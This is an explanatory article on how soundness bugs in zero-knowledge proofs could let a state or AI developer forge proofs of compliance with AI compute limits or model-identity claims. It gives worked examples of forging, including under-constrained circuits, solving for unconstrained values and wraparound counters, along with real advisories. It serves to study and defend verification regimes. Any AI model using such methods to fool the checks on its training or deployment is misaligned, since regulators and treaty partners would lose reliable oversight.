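# Undiscovered soundness bugs in the cryptographic verification of AI treaties and audits

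## Proofs, soundness and a prover with a motive to cheat

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a claim about secret data is true without revealing the data. Computer scientists first described such proofs in 1985. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues write in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) that these proofs were long seen as a theoretical construct, until blockchain payment networks began using them. One of those networks, Zcash, has had serious flaws in its own proofs. Researchers now propose that a state or an AI developer use zero-knowledge proofs to show that it kept to an agreed limit, such as a limit on the computing power used for a training run, while keeping its models and data secret.

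The United Nations (2025) defines verification broadly as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. For advanced AI, its list of claims worth checking includes properties of a training run, evaluation results and the amount of compute (processing power) in use. The parties who could supply the evidence have reasons to withhold it. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear revealing the insights behind their commercial lead. Bamberger and colleagues call this a "verification dilemma", in which a party must either disclose too much or prove nothing.

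Zero-knowledge proofs resolve the dilemma only if false claims fail the check. A soundness bug is an error in design or code that lets a false claim pass. If the verifier does not know about the bug, a state or developer could exceed its limit and still have all its proofs accepted. Nobody faces this situation with AI today, because existing rules rely on developers' own reports. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on agreements between rival states, proposes evaluating evidence inside isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B" if and when they mature.

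### A compute limit, proved without showing the model

The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations as having systemic risk. A treaty could make a similar threshold a limit on training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes how a developer might prove that it stayed below such a limit. The scheme is only a design, but it contains all the parts that matter here.

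The developer is the *prover*, the party that makes a claim and produces the proof. The auditor is the *verifier* and checks proofs by running the verifier software. Before training starts, the developer publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that binds the developer to particular data without revealing them. Bamberger and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box handed to the other side. The recipient cannot look inside, and the sender can no longer change the contents. In the compute case, the commitment covers a description of the model and training procedure, the dataset, the starting weights (the numbers that training will adjust) and the declared ceiling. The developer discloses the ceiling and keeps the description of the model private.

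During training the developer keeps a running count of operations. The total after step t is F(t) = F(t−1) + the number of operations in step t, and each proof must also show that F(t) does not exceed the ceiling. The private data used to make the proof, such as weights, training examples and intermediate results, form the *witness*. The witness must satisfy the *circuit*, a set of equations called *constraints* that define a valid computation. The prover fills in the values, and the verifier software checks, without seeing them, that they satisfy every equation.

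At the end, the auditor has the fingerprint, the ceiling, the counter and a proof of roughly 200 kilobytes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes other proposals that apply the same techniques to a model's answers, or to properties of training such as added privacy noise.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system of this kind must have three properties. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) define them in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* for a setting where the AI system is the prover, but the definitions are standard.

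*Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim can convince the verifier. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a model's trainer proves facts about training to an auditor. Completeness here means that if the committed weights and the claimed result fit the declared computation, the trainer can produce a proof that an honest auditor accepts.

*Soundness* means that the verifier has at most a negligible chance of accepting a false claim, even if the prover deviates from the protocol. *Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. More exactly, the verifier could have generated everything it sees on its own, knowing only that the claim is true.

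Bamberger and colleagues borrow a story that shows where the small probability in soundness comes from. A man boasts to a mathematician that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. She has him look at the tree, secretly removes a handful, has him look again and asks how many she took. Suppose each handful is equally likely to hold any number of needles from 1 to 16. A bluffer has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing right, and his chance of doing so 32 times in a row is (1/16)^32, or 2^−128. She learns nothing about the tree, since she already knew the size of each handful.

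Cryptographers write the general bound like this:

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } x] \le 2^{-\lambda} \quad \text{for every false claim } x$$

The bound has to hold for every strategy available to a prover with feasible computing power. λ is the security level in bits, and the Ethereum Foundation (2025) targets 128 bits. At that level, a single attempt succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and a prover who made a trillion attempts would have about one chance in 2^88.

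AI proofs may not reach that level even in theory. The compute scheme checks a random sample of training steps, because proving all of them would take too much computation. If a developer falsified 1 percent of the steps and the auditor sampled a thousand, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the chance of missing every false one at about 4 in 100,000. They acknowledge that this is not a "clean full-stack" claim of 2^−128. Sampling is still a useful deterrent, provided the check on each sampled step is sound.

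An ordinary inspector who doubts a figure can ask for the ledger. A verifier of zero-knowledge proofs cannot, because the proofs are designed to keep the underlying data hidden, so the verifier must rely entirely on the equations and the software that checks them. Not every claim can be proved in zero knowledge. Chiesa and colleagues prove that when a check depends on outside answers, such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory test, no general zero-knowledge method exists unless the outside source signs its answers. This limit does not apply to a count of operations, which is ordinary computation.

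### Three places where soundness can fail

In the pine tree example, if the mathematician holds the needles where the man can see them, the man is right in every round. The calculation that gave 2^−128 is still correct, but it applies only to a protocol that is designed properly and carried out exactly. A prover who knows of a soundness bug can often cheat successfully whenever he likes. The bug can be in the mathematics of the protocol, in the circuit or in the verifier software.

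Some proof systems owe part of their advertised security to unproven mathematical conjectures. The Ethereum Foundation warns that each time a conjecture is disproved, the systems that rely on it lose bits of security, so a system advertised at 100 bits might really offer 80. These losses are gradual and tend to happen in public. A mistake in a protocol's published description is worse, because every team that implements the protocol may copy it. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of flaws in deployed proof systems, gives the example of "Frozen Heart", a vulnerability that entered several implementations because the original papers left out details the programmers needed.

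**The circuit.** Here the protocol may be perfect and still prove the wrong thing. Suppose the ceiling is 15 units of compute. The developer has committed to a run of n = 5 steps at k = 4 units each, which comes to 20, so its claim to be under the ceiling is false. Circuits work with whole numbers that wrap around at some prime, say 101, and they have no "less than" sign. To express "the total c is at most 15", the circuit's author introduces the unused remainder s and demands that four binary digits suffice to write it:

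1. c = n · k
2. c + s = 15
3. s = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃
4. bᵢ · (bᵢ − 1) = 0 for each of the four digits, which forces each to be 0 or 1

With all the equations in place, the developer can't find a witness because none exists. The total has to be 20, so s has to be −5, which wraps around to 96, but four binary digits can only represent numbers up to 15.

Suppose the author forgets equation 1. The developer's own program still calculates c by multiplying n and k, but the circuit no longer requires it to. A cheating developer can write c = 12, s = 3, b₀ = b₁ = 1 and b₂ = b₃ = 0, and every remaining equation holds. The commitment to 5 steps of 4 units also remains valid, because nothing connects it to c. The resulting proof is valid, but it shows only that *some* number is at most 15. Cryptographers call such a circuit *under-constrained* because it lacks an equation it needs, which lets the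 prover choose a value that the circuit should have fixed.

Routine testing would probably miss this bug, because it appears only when someone edits the witness by hand. If a tester gives the honest program an over-limit run, the program calculates 20, fails to find the digits and correctly produces no proof.

Circuits leave some values to the prover because checking an answer often takes much less computation than calculating it. Chaliasos and colleagues explain that, to establish that a number X is not zero, a circuit can let the prover supply a second number H and check the single equation X · H = 1, instead of working through a long chain of multiplications. The circuit's author must remember to constrain every value supplied this way. Compilers add a further risk, since an overly aggressive optimisation can remove a constraint that the author did write.

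**The verifier software.** In textbook protocols, the verifier sends the prover random challenges. Deployed systems usually compute each challenge by hashing everything in the exchange so far, so that the prover has to fix its values before it learns the challenge. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, describes six systems, most of them general proof systems for running programs (zkVMs), in which programmers had left some of the claimed values out of the hash. A prover could look at the challenge first and then choose those values to fit. OtterSec's researchers showed how to get proofs of false statements accepted, including a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers have since fixed all six systems, four of them within a week of the report, and each fix took one or two lines of code.

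Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024, of which 124 broke soundness, 14 completeness and 3 zero knowledge. Circuits accounted for 99 of the 141, and 95 of those were missing constraints; 14 had the same cause as the toy example, a value that the program assigned but no equation determined. The other 42 were in compilers, proof-system code and surrounding applications. These numbers reflect where people looked as well as where bugs lie. Most of the circuit flaws were found in paid security audits, which found no compiler flaws in this sample, and the researchers warn that less conspicuous kinds may be just as common. Still, the predominance of soundness bugs makes sense, because honest users get error messages and complain when completeness breaks but notice nothing when soundness does.

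### A payment user and a state are different provers

Nearly all experience with soundness bugs comes from blockchains, where the typical cheater is in a different position from a state under a treaty.

A user of a private payment system is one of many provers who all submit the same sort of claim. If he can forge a proof, he can, in the Ethereum Foundation's words, "mint tokens from nothing". But a forged token is worth little until he spends or sells it. He has to do that in markets outside the proof system, where other people count balances and watch prices because their own money is at stake.

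A state or an AI developer is the only source of proofs about itself, because nobody else holds its witness, and there is no large group of similar provers to compare it with. It benefits as soon as the verifier accepts a false proof, with nothing to cash out afterward. It can also spend a long time looking for a bug. In the compute scheme, the checking program is public so that both sides can trust it, which also lets the prover's cryptographers study it. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break the secure hardware that current AI verification pilots use, and cryptographic proofs would face the same adversaries.

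Some blockchain payment systems let only authorised parties submit proofs, because typically only the party that makes the proofs can exploit a circuit flaw. Chaliasos and colleagues note that this leaves the authorised party free to cheat. The defence therefore does not work for AI verification, where the authorised party is the one under suspicion.

A state would not necessarily choose to forge a proof. It might find building a hidden data centre cheaper, and it has more to lose than a thief if caught.

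### Treaties and audits

Under a treaty, each side is both prover and verifier. If the United States and China agreed on limits, to take Harack's example, each would submit its own proofs and check the other's, quite possibly with the same software. If one side found a bug in that software, the bug would help it forge proofs, but it would also know that the other side's proofs might be worthless. Reporting the bug would stop both sides from exploiting it, so deciding whether to report it would be awkward.

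*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, describes a framework that starts from declarations and is meant to account for all of a prover's large-scale compute. If all the claims in the framework are true, together they imply that the prover has not used that compute to break the rules. The inference needs every claim, so one forged proof in the right place is enough to invalidate it.

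In an audit, a developer submits proofs to a regulator, an inspectorate or a private auditor, which only checks them. Because the auditor has no compliance proofs of its own to forge, it gains nothing as a prover from a soundness bug and has a clear interest in getting it fixed. Each party may still have secrets to protect, as each did when the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic demonstrated a joint check of private data, using secure hardware rather than zero-knowledge proofs. But an audit examines only the developer's conduct, and a regulator with legal powers can demand records or inspect the premises if a proof looks doubtful. A treaty partner can do so only if the treaty grants those rights.

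## What AI proofs would claim and what they rest on

Proofs could show how much compute an AI developer used in a training run, whether the run followed the declared procedure, and which model produced a particular reply. At the scale of today's large models, working software exists only for proving which model produced a reply. Anthropic published a prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Proofs of the compute and procedure used in a large training run exist only as a design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

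| Claim | What the verifier sees | What stays secret | What an accepted proof establishes, if the software is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run stayed under the compute ceiling | The ceiling, the running total and the number of steps | The model's design, its weights and the data | The operations in the committed description add up to no more than the ceiling |
| The run followed the declared procedure | Fingerprints of the description, data, weights and intermediate results, and of the network traffic | Everything behind the fingerprints | The parts of the run that the auditor sampled match the committed description |
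| This model gave this answer | A fingerprint of the weights, the model's architecture, the prompt and the reply | The weights | The checked parts of the reply are what an integer version of the committed model would give |

### Compute used

This design calculates compute from the private description of the run, called the *training specification*, instead of measuring it with an instrument on the chips. The specification lists every operation in a training step along with its dimensions, and multiplying two tables of numbers of a known size always takes the same number of arithmetic operations. A program can therefore calculate the count for each step and add it to the running total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this to add fewer than 100 constraints to each step's proof. They estimate that the proof of one training step would take about 26 trillion constraints in total for a model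 the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights.

If the software is sound, a developer cannot falsify the compute total for the run it declares. To exceed the ceiling undetected, it would have to declare a smaller run than the one it actually performs, for example by specifying a model half as wide as the real one. The compute claim is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the real run matched its specification.

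Anyone can also estimate the model's size from the public figures by dividing the running total by the number of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that an auditor could infer the approximate scale, but say that the rules their scheme would serve already require developers to disclose it.

A treaty might also restrict what compute is used for, which inspectors cannot determine from the total amount used. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* aims for records detailed enough to identify each pass through a model. An inspector could then tell training apart from inference (running a finished model) and check that only approved models run.

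### The course of a training run

The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the starting weights. It uses *Merkle trees*, which combine the hashes of many pieces of data in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The developer can later use one piece in a proof and show that it belongs under the published root without revealing the rest. At every training step, it publishes further roots for six intermediate results in each layer of the model. It chains these together so that it cannot replace an old entry without changing every later one.

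The checks also require the developer to repeat any step later and get exactly the same bits. GPUs, the chips used for training, do not normally guarantee this because they add long lists of numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish. Each addition rounds its result, so a different order can give a different sum. The developer has to force a fixed order, which slows training.

Every record described so far comes from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. To get an independent record, the auditor installs a passive *network tap* on the cables between the machines, which hashes the messages that pass. In a weaker version, programmable network cards in the developer's own machines hash the messages and sign the results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that any regime meant to withstand well-resourced adversaries needs the physical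 tap. Neither version can observe traffic inside a single machine, where GPUs exchange data over their own links.

The *genesis proof* comes next. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer runs one full training step on them from the committed starting weights. The developer then proves that it used the examples the auditor picked, that the step followed the specification, and that the resulting weights form the first link of the public chain. The developer publishes its commitments before it knows which examples the auditor will pick, so it cannot prepare a fake step in advance. An accepted genesis proof connects the specification to one real step, but it does not verify the later steps or the total compute.

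*Step proofs* check a sample of the rest of the run. Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random seed that determines which steps, layers and individual numbers to check. After the developer has published its records, the auditor signs the last entry to freeze the chain, then reveals the seed. If the developer knew the seed earlier, it could confine every deviation to parts of the run that wouldn't be checked.

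To answer a challenge, the developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its GPUs and passes the intermediate values to the zkVM as *hints*. The zkVM runs a checker program rather than the training itself. The program confirms that each hint belongs under a published root and recalculates the sampled numbers. With 4,605 random entries sampled from one table of results, a change to at least 1 percent of the entries would go undetected with a probability of about 10^−20. Other equations link the samples by requiring that each layer's output be the next layer's input and that each new set of weights follow from the old one.

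The running compute counter rides on these step proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to use more compute than the counter shows:

- A wider model has differently shaped tables of weights, so opening a committed weight at a challenged position fails.
- A deeper model produces results that do not match the declared last layer, and it sends more traffic between machines.
- Extra training data shows up when the auditor opens the inputs of random steps and finds examples that are missing from the committed dataset.
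- Extra steps create extra rounds of network traffic, which the tap counts.

For extra data they give a simple formula. If the real dataset is α times as large as the declared one and the auditor opens the inputs of Q random steps, then

$$P(\text{detect}) = 1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Two openings catch a tenfold excess with 99 percent probability. Catching a doubling with the same probability takes seven openings, and catching a 10 percent excess takes 49.

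A soundness bug in the zkVM could defeat the checks on width and data, but it would not affect the check for extra steps. For that check, the auditor compares the tap's count with the length of the published chain, which needs no cryptographic proof. The openings that would expose a wider model or a larger dataset take place inside the proof.

Hardware faults complicate all these exact comparisons. At published error rates, a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would have roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. An affected step would fail the check even if the developer was honest. If the auditor excuses such failures, a cheating developer could pass off a deliberate change as a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling the two apart as an open problem.

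### Estimates for a system nobody has built

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Most of that range comes from a small experiment, in which forcing a fixed order of additions slowed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs by 1.6 percent for short texts and 8.2 percent for longer ones. They applied these figures to a model almost sixty times as large, which Meta trained on about 16,000 GPUs, and added estimates for hashing and storage. The total leaves out tensor parallelism, a common way to split large calculations among GPUs. In their tests, the available fixed-order settings for it lost 64 to 89 percent of the communication bandwidth, and they expect that someone will have to write a replacement.

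By one estimate, making the proofs for a mix of 10,000 small challenges, 600 medium ones and 10 full-step ones would add about $326,000, or a third of a percent, to the cost of a $100 million training run. Auditors who only care about the compute ceiling could spend $15,000 to $25,000. But the estimate's general worst case, 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges, would cost $7 million to $14 million. A negotiator should not assume that the low price includes the strongest assurance.

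A deployable proof of concept is forecast within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. That forecast depends on coordinated progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each weight. Nobody has proved it in zero knowledge for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. The first target is a model with one million weights, and if that is impossible, the protocol needs a new design.

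The base design also covers only dense models, in which every weight takes part in every calculation. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text), reinforcement learning after the main training phase, or training spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these as additions to the design, but say that developers increasingly rely on the first two.

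### The trusted base

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor has to trust one public program (the checker), the specifications of the precompiles, and the soundness of the zkVM's proof system. The checker is the same for every model, so outside experts could inspect it once and keep using it.

The list is short partly because each item is large. The precompiles, for example, are one item, but the design needs eight of them, and one accounts for more than 99 percent of all constraints. That precompile multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a 32-bit running sum. Circuits don't natively support the floating-point numbers that GPUs use, so it must split each number into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, then reproduce the official rounding rule with equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues guess that this takes about 90 constraints (between 50 and 150).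 The circuit would have to be new, and a missing equation in it would affect nearly every calculation the proofs cover.

Different chips add and round numbers differently, so each type of GPU currently needs its own hand-built version. A version that accepts results the chip would not produce would contain a soundness bug.

Hints are another place where an equation could be missing. With hints, the proofs take roughly 100,000 times less computation than repeating the calculation inside the zkVM, but the checker has to constrain every hint.

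Some software, such as a converter that translates training code into the specification, stays outside the trusted base. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' analysis, bugs in the converter would only cause honest proofs to fail, because the auditor checks the run against the committed specification, however that specification was produced.

The trusted base also includes things the short list omits. The appendix assumes that nobody has compromised the network tap and that the developer has not colluded with whoever controls it. A state that could not break the cryptography might target the tap instead. In the basic version, a secret key protects the tap's records, and the developer's side shares custody of that key. The appendix also describes the zkVM's program as compiled from the specification, so a system built that way would have to trust the compiler too.

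### What RISC Zero's advisories show

The design's reference zkVM is RISC Zero, which runs programs written for a standard type of processor. Its builders have published several security advisories, which give some idea of how far "the soundness of the zkVM" can be assumed.

OSV's June advisory *GHSA-g3qg-6746-3mg9* (2025) describes a missing constraint in the circuit that defines the processor's instructions. It affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 and every instruction that reads two inputs from registers, the processor's small storage slots, and writes a result to a third. A malicious prover could make the virtual machine treat the first input as equal to the second. If the checker had used one of these instructions to test whether the running total was greater than the ceiling, the prover could have made it compare a number with itself. The test would then have found the total within the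 ceiling, because no number is greater than itself.

Christoph Hochrainer reported the flaw through a bug bounty programme. RISC Zero rated it critical and paid him, according to the copy of the advisory in GitLab's database. Yet the severity score in OSV's entry is only 2.7 out of 10, or "low". The score measures how much damage an attacker can do to the vulnerable computer, and a forged proof leaves the computer running normally. An inspectorate that sorted its updates by this score would have put the fix for a soundness bug near the bottom of its list.

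In August 2025 RISC Zero disclosed another under-constrained flaw, this time in division (GCVE, *GHSA-f6rc-24x4-ppxp*, 2025). The training design would need its own new division circuit for floating-point numbers.

The flaw of October 2025 was outside the circuits. OSV's *CVE-2025-61588* (2025) explains that when a program inside the zkVM requested outside data, the prover's machine could send a crafted response that overwrote parts of the program's memory, letting the prover run code of its choosing in the program. The severity score was 9.3, or "critical". A bug in this channel is worrying for AI training because the checker depends on a constant supply of hints from the developer's machines.

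According to GitLab's entry, the repair required no change to the proof system or circuits. Developers had to rebuild their programs with the corrected library and switch to the new *image ID*, the fingerprint a verifier uses to identify which program a proof refers to. Under a treaty, both sides would have to agree on the new fingerprint and stop accepting the old one. Auditing the checker's own source code would not have been enough, because the flaw was in a library it used.

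A 2024 advisory described a potential weakness in RISC Zero's zero-knowledge property, which is meant to keep private inputs secret, though the maintainers knew of no attack. AI verification needs this secrecy, whereas most applications, according to GitLab's copy of the advisory, mainly need correct results and short proofs.

Switching to a different zkVM would not obviously help, although the training design allows it. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a tool that runs generated programs on several zkVMs and looks for wrong behaviour. The tool found seven new bugs in three of RISC Zero's competitors, SP1, Pico and OpenVM, and reproduced a known soundness bug in RISC Zero. The new bugs affected completeness and correctness, so they show that these systems still contain ordinary mistakes, but not that anyone could have forged proofs. RISC Zero's longer public record of bugs may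 also reflect a bounty programme that works. Advisories list only the flaws that someone found and reported, so a treaty partner cannot use them to determine how many remain.

### Which model gave an answer

FlashProve addresses a smaller problem and already runs. A customer who sends a question to an online model cannot tell whether the provider used a cheaper model instead. A safety evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. With FlashProve, the provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches a proof to a reply. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

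Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. On a single H100, a data-centre GPU, the prover handled about 110 tokens per second. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Before the first proof, the provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. That commitment then covers some 16 million requests.

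FlashProve is much faster than earlier attempts. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that a previous system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. At its own rate, FlashProve would take about nine seconds. All these figures rest on Anthropic's own measurements.

Proving still takes much more computation than running the model. Anthropic measured roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Ticong specifies in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison was with processing prompts. The main test checked one generated token per request, but checking every token of the reply did not measurably change the speed.

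At that cost, a provider would probably prove only a sample of its replies. The sample has to be unpredictable, because a provider that knew which requests would need a proof could send those to the approved model and the rest to another. The *System Overview* deals with this by sampling from records the prover has already committed to, much as the training design keeps its seed secret until the chain is frozen.

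FlashProve claims only that an integer version of the model, with weights compressed to four bits, gave the answer by always picking the highest-scoring next token. Commercial services generally use floating-point numbers and often choose among likely tokens at random. Ticong reports a test in which none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider running its usual software would therefore fail this strict check, so the mismatch does not suggest that anyone swapped the model.

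A provider can solve this by serving the integer version to its customers. Alternatively, the verifier can accept tokens that score close to the top, a looser rule that FlashProve supports. But as Ticong points out, passing the looser rule does not establish how the provider generated the text. A cheater could also use the tolerance to substitute a similar model, without exploiting any bug. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that proving a converted version of a model is acceptable for inference but not for training. The 192 replies suggest that the conversion is a practical problem for inference too.

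Requests to FlashProve can also be at most 1,024 tokens long, far shorter than many real conversations. The system hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's soundness with a formal tool, but that guarantee does not apply to the fast verifier software. FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, which the training design does not yet cover, so no model could currently have both kinds of proof.

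The fingerprint must come from a trustworthy source. If the provider supplies a fingerprint and says it belongs to the approved model, a valid proof shows only that the reply came from whatever model has that fingerprint. A safety institute that tested the model could publish the fingerprint, for example, as long as it checked that the fingerprint belonged to the model it tested.

Developers have their own reasons to want such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions protection against insiders and against tampering with deployed models. A soundness bug harms a developer that uses proofs to catch intruders, which gives it a strong reason to fix the bug, but the developer could benefit from the same bug when proving its compliance to a regulator.

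### What a sound proof leaves out

Even if all this software were free of bugs, a proof about a training run would cover only a run that the developer declared. A secret data centre publishes no commitments, has no auditor's tap on its cables and produces no proofs, so every proof from the declared sites can be true while a much larger run goes on elsewhere. Finding such a site requires other means, such as chip records, power data, satellite images or informants.

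The ceiling also applies to one run at a time. A developer could finish a declared run just under the limit, copy the weights to an undeclared site and continue training there. The proof about the declared run would still be true even though the finished model used more compute than the treaty allowed. Proofs of inference might narrow this gap if a regulator required every public model to match the final weights of a declared run. Someone would first have to connect the two systems, since FlashProve's fingerprint is of a compressed integer version of the model and the training chain ends with floating-point weights. The requirement would not cover a model kept for internal or military use.

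A developer can prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, flagged less than a set fraction of a sample of an AI model's training data, but the proof does not make the classifier better at recognising dangerous material. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hide forbidden content inside the committed dataset, and that catching this takes denser sampling than checking a compute limit does.

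Verifying a model's identity also does not show that it will behave well. Ticong notes that accuracy, safety and suitability for a task need separate evaluation. A proof can show that an approved model wrote a reply even if the reply contains instructions for an attack that the approval process did not anticipate.

No current law or international agreement appears to require zero-knowledge proofs about AI. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act relies on self-reporting for its compute threshold, as did a United States executive order revoked in 2025. For inference, ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* raises the possibility of a regulator demanding proof that a company serves only approved models. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the FlashProve system.

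## How one missing check lets false claims pass

Suppose a treaty limits a training run to 50 units of compute. A developer has already used 45, and each further step uses 10. An honest developer has to stop, because one more step would take the total to 55.

The developer proves its running total using a circuit with two rules for each step. F(t) is the total after step t, and d(t) is the amount the developer declares for that step.

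1. F(t) = F(t−1) + d(t)
2. F(t) ≤ 50

Both rules are correct, but neither connects d(t) to the compute the step uses. The developer's ordinary program sets d(t) to 10, but a cheating developer can edit the witness and change it to 1.

| Further steps | Real total | Proved total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 55 | 46 |
| 2 | 65 | 47 |
| 3 | 75 | 48 |
| 4 | 85 | 49 |
| 5 | 95 | 50 |

The verifier software accepts all five proofs. The developer could also have declared 0 each time and continued indefinitely, though an auditor might have been suspicious of a counter that never changed.

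A single constraint closes the gap:

3. d(t) = the number of operations that the committed specification gives for step t

Here the specification gives 10 for every step, so the first extra step must bring the total to 55, which breaks rule 2. No witness therefore exists. The training design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues includes the third rule, but a programmer could still fail to enforce it by letting the developer's machine supply the figure for each step as a hint and forgetting to check it.

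The developer needs to lie at only one step to make every later total wrong. Circuit arithmetic wraps around at a prime, so if the prime is 1,009, declaring 964 for one step takes the total from 45 to 1,009, which the circuit treats as 0. The developer can then declare the true amount, 10, for each of the next four steps and finish with a proved total of 40.

### Solving for the free value

Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, give a precise test for this kind of mistake. For a given program and input, a zkVM's equations should allow exactly one record of the computation. If they allow none, the system rejects honest work, and if they allow more than one, a prover can pick the record that suits it. Their simplest example is a program that adds 3 and 1. A correct circuit allows only the answer 4, but a circuit with one link missing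 might also allow 7. In the compute counter, the first extra step can end on any whole number from 0 to 50 if the third rule is missing, so the circuit accepts 51 wrong totals and rejects the right one.

A forger starts with the claim it wants the verifier to accept and puts that claim into the equations. It then finds a value that the programmers left free and solves for whatever makes the equations balance, which it can do without getting lucky or breaking the cryptography.

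Programmers leave values unconstrained through ordinary mistakes. Of the 99 circuit flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues collected, 34 came from incorrectly translating a program's logic into equations. Another 25 came from unconstrained inputs, some of which the programmer expected other code to constrain. Orchard, one of Zcash's private payment systems, also had a missing constraint.

### Zero costly operations

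A case very similar to the toy counter occurred in April 2026. Google's Quantum AI group said it had found a way for a quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography with far fewer resources. This cryptography protects cryptocurrencies, among other things. The group did not want to publish the method, so it published zero-knowledge proofs of the resources the method would need. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm then forged a better result.

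Google's secret was a list of operations for a quantum computer. A public checking program, running inside the zkVM SP1, simulated the list on 9,024 random inputs to confirm that it gave correct answers. The program also counted the operations, the quantum bits (qubits) and the *Toffoli gates*, a type of operation especially hard to carry out on quantum hardware. In its proof with the lower Toffoli count, Google claimed at most 2.1 million of these gates. Trail of Bits produced a proof with a reported count of zero, although the list behind it contained 5,980,691.

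The checking program decided in one place whether to raise the Toffoli counter and in another which operation to perform. It did not check that each operation's type was one of the 18 it supported. With an invalid type, the program could skip the counting and still perform the operation. The Google programmers had turned off some memory safety checks, and Trail of Bits presumed they did so because checks that run millions of times make a proof require much more computation.

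A second oversight let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output. This allowed the forged list to erase information, which quantum operations of this kind cannot do, so no quantum computer could run it. It still passed every test and, with some further optimisation, beat Google's published figures for total operations (8.3 million against 17 million) and qubits (1,164 against 1,175).

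SP1 worked as intended. It correctly proved that the checking program had run on some private input and produced these numbers. The numbers were false because the program was flawed. Google has since patched it, and Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims are unaffected.

The compute checker in the training design would also be a public program that reads a private description of a computation and reports how many operations it uses. The flaw let the forger report any number of Toffoli gates, not just zero, which looks suspicious for this task. A developer using a similar flaw to hide excess compute would choose a believable total.

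### Six proof systems with the same omission

In March 2026, OtterSec reported on six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Their verifier software mistakenly left some values out of the hash that produces the random challenges.

A small equation shows how leaving a value out of the hash can let a false claim pass. Suppose the software accepts a proof if a · v + b = c, where the prover supplies v and the challenge determines a, b and c. If v is included in the hash, changing v produces a new challenge and changes a, b and c unpredictably, so the prover can't solve for v. If v is left out, a, b and c stay fixed when v changes, and the prover can solve the equation. For example, if it is 3v + 4 = 19, the prover can supply v = 5, whether or not 5 is the true value.

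In several of the six systems, the forger had to solve only a few equations of this simple type. Ceno's equations reduced to a quadratic, and Cairo-M's were harder but still solvable.

| System | What the hash left out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed sums used in checking the computation | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's share of a balance that must come to zero | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
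| Cairo-M | Public inputs and outputs, and the machine's final state | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Ceno | Summary values for reads, writes and table lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| Expander | Public inputs | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
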